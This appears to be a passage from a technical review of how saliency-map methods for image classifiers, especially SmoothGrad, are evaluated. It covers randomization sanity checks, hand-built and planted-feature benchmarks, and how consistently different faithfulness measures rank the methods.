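These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network, but they don't show that it is safe to use on ordinary tasks. The revised measure is easy to pass, because a method generally needs to respond to the network on only one of the tasks. A doctor looking at the bone X-ray still couldn't tell from the Guided Backpropagation map whether the network had been trained. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples and did not test SmoothGrad.

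Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes more narrowly that a failed weight randomization check applies only to the combination of method, network and task tested. Binder and colleagues cite similar findings by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who found that the same methods did well or badly depending on the model and task.

### Object detectors

The type of network can matter more than the saliency method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the checks to three networks that locate and name objects in photographs. The paper tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, but not SmoothGrad on plain gradients.

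They scored the weight check by eye on 15 detections, with a maximum score of 7. A map lost points if, for example, it still resembled the output of an edge detector after randomization, and gained points if its texture changed. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD scored 5 with all four methods. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with Integrated Gradients but only 1 with Guided Backpropagation.

Averaging over noisy copies didn't change any of the scores. This is weak evidence that smoothing has no effect, because a scale with so few levels would show only large differences.

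Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the two methods behave alike on it, and Guided Backpropagation's perfect score there is weak evidence of how it performs on other networks. Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern after randomization, and SSIM stayed high even when the pattern shifted across the image, because the patterns were alike.

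For the label check, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a version of SSD to find marine debris, using random class labels and noisy object positions. All the methods passed. The paper concludes that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both checks, but the label check used only SSD, so the experiments don't support that conclusion.

### Why the weight check favours noisy maps

A low similarity score counts as a good result in the weight check, and random noise reliably produces one. Binder and colleagues prove that if the two maps have zero or positive covariance, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random scores each time would reach this minimum. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalized maps. Adebayo and colleagues found near-zero values for random noise,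 which would be a nearly perfect score for an explanation method.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. Binder and colleagues argue that this helps the plain gradient pass randomization tests more than it helps smoothed methods such as SmoothGrad. They did not include SmoothGrad in their experiments.

A simple model shows how large the bias could be. Suppose each plain gradient map is the sum of two parts that both average zero. One part, with a variance of 1, comes from the architecture and the image and stays the same after randomization. The other, with a variance of 9, is grain that changes completely. If the constants in SSIM are negligible, the similarity before and after randomization is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. If SmoothGrad averages 50 copies with independent grain, the grain's variance falls to 0.18 while the first part stays the same, so the similarity rises to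 1/1.18, or about 0.85.

SmoothGrad appears far less sensitive to the weights than the plain gradient, but only because it removes noise. The part of the map that survives randomization is the same for both methods.

Whether this counts against SmoothGrad depends on whether the grain describes the network accurately. The plain gradient is computed without random numbers, so its grain changes only because the weights have changed. Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments with softer activations suggest that the grain is partly accurate. If it is accurate, SmoothGrad has lost real information and deserves a worse score. If the grain has little to do with how the network responds to visible changes, the plain gradient's better score is an artifact. The weight check can't distinguish these cases. Noise also can't be the only influence on the scores, because smoothing lowered the similarity of signed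 maps in Yeh and colleagues' test.

Binder and colleagues doubted the weight check because its results conflicted with those of a removal test. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 images and tested three ImageNet classifiers on the results. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, despite doing much worse in the weight check. So did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

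The disagreement doesn't show which test is wrong. Removing whole patches may favour maps whose high scores cluster, as Song and colleagues found for ROAR and ROAD. Several members of the team helped invent LRP, one of the methods that score poorly on the weight check. But their proofs about noise don't depend on the removal test and are the stronger part of their case.

### When a map should stay the same

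Randomizing the top layers doesn't erase everything the network has learned, so a faithful map should sometimes keep part of its structure. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can respond to it either, whatever its weights. Binder and colleagues made LRP maps for VGG16 before and after randomizing the layers above the twelfth. The maps showed the surface of a lake and an area of grass as irrelevant both times.

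Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The network was still doing much the same thing, so a saliency map that changed completely would have been wrong.

The third reason is that strongly activated regions tend to dominate the network's output even after randomization, and will often dominate a faithful map too. Suppose that a neuron receives two equally large groups of inputs, that every input in the first group is five times as strong as every input in the second, and that all the weights are random with a mean of zero. When the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's exceeds it only about 6% of the time.

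These arguments become weaker as randomization reaches the bottom of the network, because fewer learned layers remain to preserve anything. They don't explain why Guided Backpropagation gave the same map of the bone X-ray for a network with completely random weights.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only to test whether randomization changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. By that standard, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both respond to what the network has learned, and the difference between their scores is no reason to prefer either. Binder and colleagues also suggest that randomizing from the bottom up might work better because it removes the strongly activated features first.

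### Revised checks

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) present two new versions of the weight check. Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no measure of similarity between maps. Hedström and colleagues report that both versions are more reliable than the original.

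Reducing noise by sampling is difficult when comparing SmoothGrad with the plain gradient, because the obvious method, averaging maps over noisy copies of the image, turns the plain gradient into SmoothGrad.

Efficient MPRT deals with pure noise more directly. A method that returns random scores produces equally complex maps before and after randomization, so the test measures no increase in complexity and does not reward it. But the test could be biased toward SmoothGrad. A trained network's plain gradient map is already grainy, so its complexity may not rise much. SmoothGrad starts from a cleaner map and could show a larger increase, even if its scores are no more accurate.

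The reversed map from the linear example would still pass both versions. Reversing the order of the scores doesn't change a map's complexity, and it doesn't change the rank correlation either if the same reversal is applied before and after randomization. To catch that kind of error, an experimenter has to know beforehand which pixels the network uses.

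## Experiments with models whose relevant features are known

An experimenter can know beforehand which features a network uses by setting its weights by hand, by disconnecting parts of the image from the output, or by training it on data in which only a planted feature predicts the label. Setting the weights by hand gives the most certainty about which features the network uses, but the result is the least like an ordinary network. A network trained on planted features is more ordinary, but it may not have learned to use the features the experimenter intended.

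### Weights set by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that designing the data is not enough to know which features a network uses, because a trained network may ignore some of the features it was meant to use. They trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and a smaller one at the edge, and it learned to classify both. When they showed it the shapes separately, it classified the edge shapes correctly every time but the central ones only half the time, no better than guessing. A map that highlighted both shapes would therefore have been unfaithful to the network, even though it matched the design of the data.

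They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network takes images with four coloured patches on a dark grey background and outputs which colour has the most pixels. One part detects the colours and another counts the pixels. Pixels of the most common colour count for the answer, pixels of the other three colours count against it, and the background has no effect, so the correct map has values of 1, −1 and 0 respectively.

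To score a map, they rescale it to run from −1 to 1. If aⱼ is the map's score for pixel j and gⱼ is the correct value, then

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ| and recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|.

Precision is the share of the map's total score that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is low if the map gives relevant pixels weak scores or none. A method fails if the harmonic mean of the two is below 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad or the plain gradient. The most similar method they tested was Integrated Gradients. It failed with a black reference image and passed when the reference was the true background colour, although the two colours look almost the same (0 and 20 on a scale from 0 to 255).

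The researchers could also make the network respond unpredictably to colours it was not designed to handle, as a trained network might respond to greyed-out pixels. These responses made removal tests less reliable. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between insertion scores and the known answer fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

### A network that uses one of two features

The parts of this colour-counting network are simple enough to show how SmoothGrad might do on such a test. For whole numbers, the function

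ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − 1)

outputs 1 if x₁ is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting a step that starts at 5 from a step that starts at 4 gives a detector that outputs 1 only if x₁ is exactly 5. Between whole numbers, its output rises in a straight line from 0 at x₁ = 4 to 1 at x₁ = 5, then falls back to 0 at x₁ = 6.

Now give each network a second input, x₂, with a weight of zero. The correct map puts the whole score on x₁. With noise of σ = 1 and many samples, the maps are:

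| Network and input | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is x₁ above 0? At (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0.14, 0) | (0.14, 0) |
| Is x₁ exactly 5? At (5, 5) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.68, 0) |

For the step, the output is flat at x₁ = 2, so the plain gradient gives x₁ a score of zero and its recall is 0. About 14% of the noisy copies fall on the sloping part, so SmoothGrad gives x₁ a nonzero score. After rescaling, its map is (1, 0), and its precision and recall are both 1.

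For the detector, the input sits exactly on the peak, where the slope is 1 on one side and −1 on the other. Software commonly sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, which makes the computed slope at the peak 1, so the plain gradient gets a perfect score. SmoothGrad averages equal numbers of positive and negative slopes and gets zero, so its recall is 0. SmoothGrad-Squared is correct in both cases because squared slopes can't cancel.

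With only 50 copies, SmoothGrad's score for x₁ at the peak would be a random number, typically about 0.12 in size. Rescaling would turn it into 1 or −1, and the map would pass by luck.

Every map gives x₂ a score of zero, because the derivative of the output with respect to x₂ is zero at every noisy copy. Gradient methods cannot highlight a feature that has no connection to the output, although they can miss one that matters.

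### One behaviour at a time

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, such as a logical OR or an interaction between two features. They worked out the correct scores by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, and scored most maps by their mean squared error against these. The correct score for an input is therefore its contribution to the output, so a plain gradient would be marked wrong even on a linear model, where it returns the weights exactly.

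Their tests included gradient times input but neither SmoothGrad nor the plain gradient. Gradient times input had no error on the linear network. It did badly on a network for which a value of zero is informative, as a heart rate of zero would be, because multiplying by an input of zero makes that feature's score zero. Its error there was 11.9, while Integrated Gradients had none.

Another of their networks shows that the correct map also depends on which output it explains. Suppose two class scores are 3a + c and a + c. Raising c raises both scores equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so Lee and colleagues penalise maps that highlight c. SmoothGrad normally averages gradients of a class score, so it would give c a value of 1, which is correct for the class score but wrong for the probability.

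### Cutting regions off from the output

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) removes connections from an ordinary trained classifier without changing its weights. Its DiFull test arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid, passes each one separately through the convolutional layers, and gives each its own classification head. The class score for the top-left photograph then cannot depend on the other three. Greying out the other three would give a weaker guarantee, since a network can still respond to grey pixels.

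A map's score is the share of its positive values that fall on the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method on two networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18.

The plain gradient was close to perfect, because it is exactly zero for photographs that have no connection to the score. The main experiments left out SmoothGrad, but it would also be zero for the other three photographs, because noise in them can't affect the score. The same is true of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

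Grad-CAM did much worse. When Rao and colleagues used the same class for the top-left and bottom-right photographs, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the output. Its weights are averages over the whole feature map, so it can't distinguish the two.

DiFull can therefore catch serious mistakes, but it is an easy test for gradient-based methods. Guided Backpropagation also scored almost perfectly, even though it had produced nearly the same bone X-ray map for a trained network as for a random one. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't check whether the scores within the correct photograph are in the right places. For example, if that photograph shows a bird, a map that highlights only the sky still gets the top score.

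They also ran an older version of the test that leaves all the connections in place. In this version, positive values in gradient maps were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. The maps could be at fault, but the positive values outside the photograph could also be accurate, because when a grid contained two breeds of dog, features of one dog did raise the class score for the other.

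The supplement to *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* uses the connected version to compare SmoothGrad's averaging with blurring the finished map, for both Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. SmoothGrad used 15 noisy copies and whichever noise level between 1% and 30% worked best. Blurring still located the correct photograph much better, except for gradient times input on ResNet-18.

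However, blurring lowered the DiFull scores, because it spread values across the borders into photographs that could not affect the output. SmoothGrad cannot spread values this way. In one successful setting, the blur window was also 257 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel photographs themselves. Adding up scores over such a large area can show which photograph mattered, but not which of its pixels did.

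### Pasting objects into scenes

If the experimenter controls only the training data, the network learns its weights in the usual way. Yeh and colleagues took this approach in their study with animals and captions. Yang and Kim (2019) used it on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, and included SmoothGrad. They pasted objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, pairing every kind of object with every kind of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 images for both.

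Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about what guessing would give with ten classes. The scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The objects clearly matter much more to one network than to the other, and Yang and Kim score maps in three ways that rely on differences of this kind:

- **Model contrast** is the average score of the object's pixels in the object network's map, minus their average in the scene network's map.
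- **Input dependence** is how often the scene network's map gives the object a lower score than it gives the piece of scene that the object covers. Choosing regions at random gives about 50%.
- **Input independence** is how often a region's score changes by less than 10% when they add a dog-like pattern designed to leave the network's output almost unchanged.

SmoothGrad scored higher than the plain gradient on model contrast. Only Grad-CAM and TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept such as "dog", did better. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM scored best on the other two measures. Yang and Kim report that the remaining methods gave the harmless dog pattern much higher scores in over 80% of images.

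SmoothGrad's better contrast is evidence that averaging helps show a real difference between two networks. But contrast also tends to be larger for maps whose scores are high overall. Suppose the object's average score rises from 0.05 in one network to 0.10 in the other with the plain gradient, and from 0.20 to 0.30 with SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad then has twice the contrast (0.10 against 0.05), although its score rose by only half while the plain gradient's doubled. Capping and rescaling each map, as Yang and Kim did, doesn't prevent this, because a few bright specks can leave the rest of a grainy map with low scores.

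The plain gradient's success on input independence is also ambiguous, since a map that never changed would get a perfect score. Its input dependence result is harder to dismiss, because an unchanging map could never assign lower attribution to the object than to the scene and would fail that test.

### Making the planted feature necessary

Knowing that an object matters more to one network than to another doesn't establish the correct map for either. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) also objects that a network can ignore a planted feature if something else in the image predicts the label. The researchers tested this on another group's dataset, where the background matched the label perfectly, and found that a trained network could classify the images from the foreground alone.

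They solved this by making the original content of the images useless for predicting the label. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species, took two species at a time and reassigned the labels at random. They then chose one of the two labels and altered every image that had received it, for instance by adding a watermark or darkening the centre. A network that ignored the alteration would be right only half the time on average. They trained 100 networks and tested the maps on the 70 that were right more than 95% of the time.

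The score is the share of a map's total absolute value that falls in the region where the alteration can appear. This region counts even in unaltered images, because a missing watermark is also evidence. Zhou and colleagues expect a share close to 100% for a network that relies on the alteration.

Zhou and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (50 copies with 15% noise), Grad-CAM, LIME and a version of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. No method consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image, so pixels inside the region scored on average roughly 3.3 times as high as pixels outside. They plot SmoothGrad's results but don't give its average. For most methods and alterations, the share hardly rose during training, even as the networks became more accurate and so must have relied more on the alteration.

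These results count against using saliency maps to look for hidden artifacts. But a faithful gradient map need not place 100% of its total on the watermark, because many tiny slopes can add up to a large amount. Suppose the watermark covers 1,000 of an image's 50,176 pixels, with a slope of 1 at each, and every other pixel has a slope of 0.02 or −0.02. The small slopes add up to about 984 in absolute value, so the watermark's share is only about 50%. Yet their effects on the class score mostly cancel, and the watermark still determines the label. Smoothing would not raise this share, because the small slopes are not local fluctuations.

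SmoothGrad may have extra trouble with the alteration that replaces scattered pixels in a stripe with random colours, because it adds noise to the whole image. The network may then detect the alteration everywhere in every noisy copy. The resulting map could correctly describe the smoothed model, meaning the network's output averaged over noisy copies, and still fail to show which parts of the image the original network relied on.

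### Features that cancel noise

The known answer can be wrong if pixels outside the altered region help the network to interpret the pixels inside it. This is likely with the photographs that Zhou and colleagues darkened in the centre, although they say that the outside pixels cannot contribute to high accuracy. The centre may be dark because of the alteration or because the whole scene was dark, and a network can distinguish the two cases by comparing the centre with its surroundings.

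Suppose the brightness B of a scene is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The surroundings have brightness x₂ = B and the centre has brightness x₁ = B − 0.2y, where y is 1 for altered images and 0 for the rest. x₂ alone carries no information about y. The best possible accuracy with x₁ alone is 70%, because the brightness ranges of altered and unaltered centres overlap between 0.3 and 0.6. With both features, a network can be right every time, since x₂ − x₁ = 0.2y.

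Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it helps only by cancelling irrelevant variation in x₁. Most of the 16 features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data helped in the same way.

A network that computes x₂ − x₁ has a gradient of (−1, 1) everywhere, so SmoothGrad and the plain gradient give the same map. Half of the map's total magnitude falls outside the altered region, so it scores 50% on Zhou and colleagues' measure even though it describes the network perfectly. A map that scored 100% would not show that the network compares two regions.

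A map that is faithful to the model should give x₂ a score, even though x₂ doesn't predict the label. A gradient method uses only the network, and the same network would have the same gradients on a dataset in which x₂ did predict the label. The map therefore can't show whether x₂ is predictive, and readers need separate evidence from the data to interpret its score. The case for marking the map down is that many readers assume a highlighted feature predicts the label. They would wrongly conclude that images with bright surroundings are more likely to be altered, and in medicine a similar mistake could send researchers after a biological signal that doesn't exist.

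Even a standard based on accuracy gives x₂ some credit. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide a network's accuracy between the altered region and the rest of the image. In the brightness example, accuracy is 50% with neither feature, 70% with x₁, 50% with x₂ and 100% with both. Adding x₁ raises accuracy by 20 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, for an average of 35. The gains for x₂ are 0 and 30 points, for an average of 15. So x₂ gets 30% of the credit, although it is unrelated to the label.

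### Whether the results carry over to ordinary networks

Tests on built models give stronger evidence when a method fails than when it passes. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers usually present these methods as working for a whole class of networks, so a single failure within that class refutes the claim. Passing a test doesn't prove the claim. Yang and Kim similarly expect a method that fails a simple test to fail on more complicated images too.

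Models built with known relevant features are also good at exposing faulty code. Lee and colleagues found that a popular software library applied a normalising step at the wrong point in DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. When they corrected this, DeepLIFT's error on one network fell from 62.9 to zero. The original SmoothGrad code squared the gradients by default. A linear model with weights of 1 and 2 would have revealed this quickly, because the code would have returned 1 and 4.

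A hand-built model isn't always an easier test than a trained one. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data as their hand-built ones. The table shows the mean squared error of the maps for each.

| Behaviour | Gradient times input, hand-built | Gradient times input, trained | Integrated Gradients, hand-built | Integrated Gradients, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
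| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Interacting features | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Conflicting features | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.060 |

Some of the differences arise because the trained networks had not learned the task perfectly. That can't explain the result for OR, where their outputs were almost exactly right, yet the error of gradient times input was about 50 times smaller than on the hand-built network. The inputs in that dataset are all −1 or 1, and two networks can give the same output for every input but have very different gradients there. The result of testing a gradient method on a hand-built network therefore depends partly on the weights chosen for it.

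The exact-number detector from the worked example is an extreme case. In the colour-counting network, its peak is 2 units wide on a scale from 0 to 255, while the noise that Smilkov and colleagues recommend has a standard deviation of about 25 to 50 units. Nearly all the noisy copies would miss the peak, so SmoothGrad would assign almost no importance to pixels that the network counts. A network trained on photographs is unlikely to respond only to one exact shade, so this failure would be weak evidence about SmoothGrad on ordinary classifiers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

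DiFull has less of this problem because it uses trained weights. Rao and colleagues' longer version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found the same trends on deeper and more accurate networks. But the main finding that carries over is that gradient methods ignore regions with no connection to the output. In an ordinary classifier, nearly every pixel has some connection, and it is difficult to determine how much each one matters.

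Zhou and colleagues suggest that before developers use a saliency method to inspect a real network, they should train a similar network that has to rely on a known feature and check that the method finds it. This would test SmoothGrad with the same architecture, kind of image and noise level as the real application. The main weakness is that the planted feature alone determines the test network's output, while an ordinary network may combine many weak clues.

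To come closer to the ordinary case, they kept each original label with probability r, so that the bird itself became partly informative. For a nearly perfect network, the altered region's share of the attribution should then be at least 1.5 − r by the Shapley calculation, or 70% when r is 0.8. The plain gradient's share fell within this range for images with a watermark, but not for images without one or for the other kinds of alteration. Testing only with watermarked images would therefore not have revealed that the method could miss a darkened centre or a blurred edge.

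## Whether different measures rank the methods alike

ROAR ranked SmoothGrad below a random ordering of the pixels, while removal tests on networks that were not retrained often ranked it above the plain gradient. Several groups have studied how much such results depend on the measure by scoring the same saliency maps with many measures and comparing the rankings.

### Reliability and validity

A measure of faithfulness is valid if it measures faithfulness, and reliable if its results are consistent. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) note that testing validity would require the true map, but testing reliability doesn't. They add that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone isn't enough. For example, a measure that always ranked the blurriest map first would be perfectly consistent but give no information about the network.

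Most of these studies compare rankings using a rank correlation. Suppose one measure ranks SmoothGrad first, Grad-CAM second and the plain gradient third, and another measure swaps the top two. Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Here the differences are 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

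Comparing only a few methods can't show much about whether two measures agree. Three methods have only six possible orders, and three of those six have a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with any fixed order. Two unrelated measures would therefore have a correlation of 0.5 or higher half the time.

### Agreement from one image to the next

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners get the same results from the same tests. They treated each image as an examiner and asked whether a measure ranks the saliency methods the same way on every image. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if the ranking is the same on every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider a measure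 unreliable if its alpha is below 0.65.

They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and explained its output for all 10,000 test images with four methods: the absolute value of the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the layers as LRP does. They used an edge detector as a control and did not test SmoothGrad.

Two of their measures were Samek and colleagues' average drop in output, one removing the most salient pixels first and the other the least salient first. For the third, they replaced 100 randomly chosen pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's saliency score with the change in output. The table shows alpha for each measure, with 100 pixels removed in the first two rows.

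| Measure | Four methods, mean colour | Four methods, random colours | With edge detector, mean colour | With edge detector, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Even at the highest value, 0.48, the rankings from different images differed about half as much as they would by chance. That value also depended on including the edge detector, which ranked low so consistently that it raised the agreement between rankings. Adding an obviously bad method to a comparison can therefore make a measure look more reliable.

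Averages can be very precise even when the ranking of methods varies a lot from image to image. If one method beats another on 55% of 10,000 images, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the first method is clearly better on average. But it will still give the worse map for 45% of new images, which matters because people usually use a saliency map to understand one prediction.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a measure is faulty, though. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes the ideal measure as one that ranks the methods identically on every image, because this makes it easier to choose a method for future use. But a method may be more faithful on some images than others. The plain gradient, for instance, fails where the class score is saturated and may do well elsewhere. A valid measure would then rank the methods differently from image to image.

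Tomsett and colleagues found a reversal between the two removal orders that is harder to justify. With mean-colour filling, gradient times input ranked best when they removed the most relevant pixels first and worst when they removed the least relevant first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best in the second case. Both give low scores to large patches of flat colour, and painting over such a patch removes little information.

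Negative scores, which gradient times input and DeepSHAP produce, also contributed. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first removes the evidence against the class, not the unimportant pixels. In this order, both methods did worse than random over the whole test set but better than random on the 1,600 images that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less. The network was more than 99% confident about 59% of the images, and removing contrary evidence can hardly raise a probability that is already so high.

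These results come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that measures can be unreliable, not as a general finding.

### SmoothGrad's rank on six measures

*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) compares eight methods, including SmoothGrad, on part of ImageNet's validation set, using two networks (ResNet-50 and VGG16) and six measures. Deletion, insertion and ROAD are removal tests. Average drop multiplies the image by the map, which darkens low-scoring pixels, and records how far the class score falls. Increase in confidence is the share of images whose class score rises after the same masking. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object, so it measures location and not faithfulness.

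They also blurred SmoothGrad's maps and repeated the tests. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The blurred maps are ranked against the other seven methods' original maps.

| Measure | Better if | SmoothGrad | Rank of 8 | SmoothGrad, blurred | Rank of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | high | 89.45% | 3 | 88.96% | 3 |
| Deletion | low | 0.101 | 4 | 0.109 | 4 |
| Insertion | high | 0.387 | 8 | 0.565 | 6 |
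| ROAD | low | 0.447 | 8 | 0.185 | 3 |
| Average drop | low | 96.99% | 8 | 49.11% | 5 |
| Increase in confidence | high | 1.67% | 8 | 15.12% | 5 |

(The paper's text says that gradient-based methods do better on ROAD, but its table puts SmoothGrad last and Integrated Gradients second to last.)

SmoothGrad came last on four of the six measures and in the top half on the other two. Blurring its maps, which adds no information about the network, moved it from last to third on ROAD. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that blurrier maps tend to score better on ROAD.

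Average drop is a particularly poor test of SmoothGrad. After rescaling, most pixels in a SmoothGrad map have scores close to zero, so multiplying the image by the map leaves it almost black. The network's confidence falls by 97% because it can't recognise a nearly black picture, whichever pixels the map ranked highest. Vandersmissen and Oramas recommend turning the map into a black-and-white mask first, so that the pixels it keeps stay at full brightness.

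### Correlations across images and across methods

Two measures can rank images similarly but rank saliency methods differently. Vandersmissen and Oramas calculated correlations between measures across images, separately for each method, after reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant better. Ranking the eight methods by their average scores instead gives very different results.

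| Measures compared | Across images, range over methods | Across the eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | −0.72 to −0.64 | −0.62 |
| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 | −0.33 |
| Insertion and ROAD | −0.90 to −0.67 | 0.90 |

Insertion and ROAD appear to give nearly opposite results across images, yet they rank the methods almost identically. The opposite results probably arise because some photographs are easier for the network than others. If the network can recognise an object from a few pixels, the class score stays high for most of the test, whatever order the pixels are added or removed in. Nearly any map will then do well on insertion, where a high score is good, and badly on deletion and ROAD, where a low score is good. Tomsett and colleagues found a similar pattern in their most-relevant-first tests, where images that scored high with one method tended to score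 high with the others (average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67).

Correlations across images therefore partly measure how robust the network is on each photograph. Subtracting the score that a random ordering gets on the same image would remove much of this effect. Vandersmissen and Oramas note that ROAD correlates strongly with simpler deletion tests, and they suggest weighing its better theoretical basis against its longer running time. But ROAD and deletion rank the methods differently, so replacing ROAD with deletion could change which method ranks first.

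With eight methods, only the correlation of 0.90 is clearly larger than chance would produce. The other two are weak evidence of disagreement, though the opposition between insertion and deletion fits earlier findings that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion.

### Changing the baseline value

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 measures to nine saliency methods, including SmoothGrad. They added three controls that don't use the network: random scores, an edge filter, and a fixed bright spot in the centre. They tested 2,000 ImageNet images on two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images on one.

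They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.82, for example, means the measures agree on 91% of the pairs. They considered two measures redundant only if τ was above 0.9.

Measures of other properties often agreed. Correlations were 0.94 to 1.0 between two measures of how concentrated a map is, and 0.88 to 1.0 between two measures of stability. But no two faithfulness measures correlated significantly on every network and dataset. The two that agreed most on ImageNet both correlate a map's scores with changes in the network's output. The correlation between them was 0.82 on ResNet-50 and 0.73 on VGG16.

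The same measure could also give different results when the baseline value changed from black to white or to random values. For deletion, some correlations between results with different baselines were below 0.2. Only a version that removes whole patches stayed above 0.85. Vandersmissen and Oramas concluded instead that such settings have little effect on rankings, because different versions of deletion and insertion had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. However, if they also calculated these correlations across images, the values may be high mostly because the same photographs are easy under every version.

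No faithfulness measure consistently ranked all three controls low. Deletion and its patch version ranked random scores well on ResNet-50. Another measure, which tests whether the class score keeps rising as more important pixels are added, ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another. Random scores also did well when Stassin and colleagues randomized the network's weights, as expected from Binder and colleagues' proofs.

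Stassin and colleagues plot SmoothGrad's ranks but discuss the measures rather than its performance. They report that gradient-based methods usually score better than other methods on the faithfulness measures because their maps are sparser, and they suggest comparing only methods that produce similar kinds of maps.

### The largest comparison

The largest of these studies, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), tested 17 methods with 20 measures on nine datasets of images, 3D scans and 3D point clouds. Eleven of the measures concern faithfulness, and the others concern stability or simplicity. The study's benchmark, LATEC, produced 326,790 saliency maps.

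On images, the 11 faithfulness measures ranked the plain gradient anywhere from 6th to 15th. They ranked LRP Attention, a method designed for transformers, 1st three times and 17th once. LRP Attention's average rank of 7.5 doesn't show how much its ranks varied, so Klein and colleagues also report the spread of each method's ranks.

They also tested whether the ranks a method received from different measures were closer together than random ranks would be. The ranks were usually close for three methods based on Shapley values. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), they were significantly closer than random in only about 27% of cases, compared with the roughly 10% expected by chance.

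Klein and colleagues included only the original methods in LATEC's main ranking, leaving out SmoothGrad and VarGrad, because a side experiment found that neither substantially improved faithfulness or stability, though SmoothGrad made the maps more concentrated. They say this contradicts Hooker and colleagues, but the large improvements in that study came from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, not from ordinary SmoothGrad. The two studies do conflict about VarGrad, but they also used different tests, since LATEC doesn't retrain networks on altered images.

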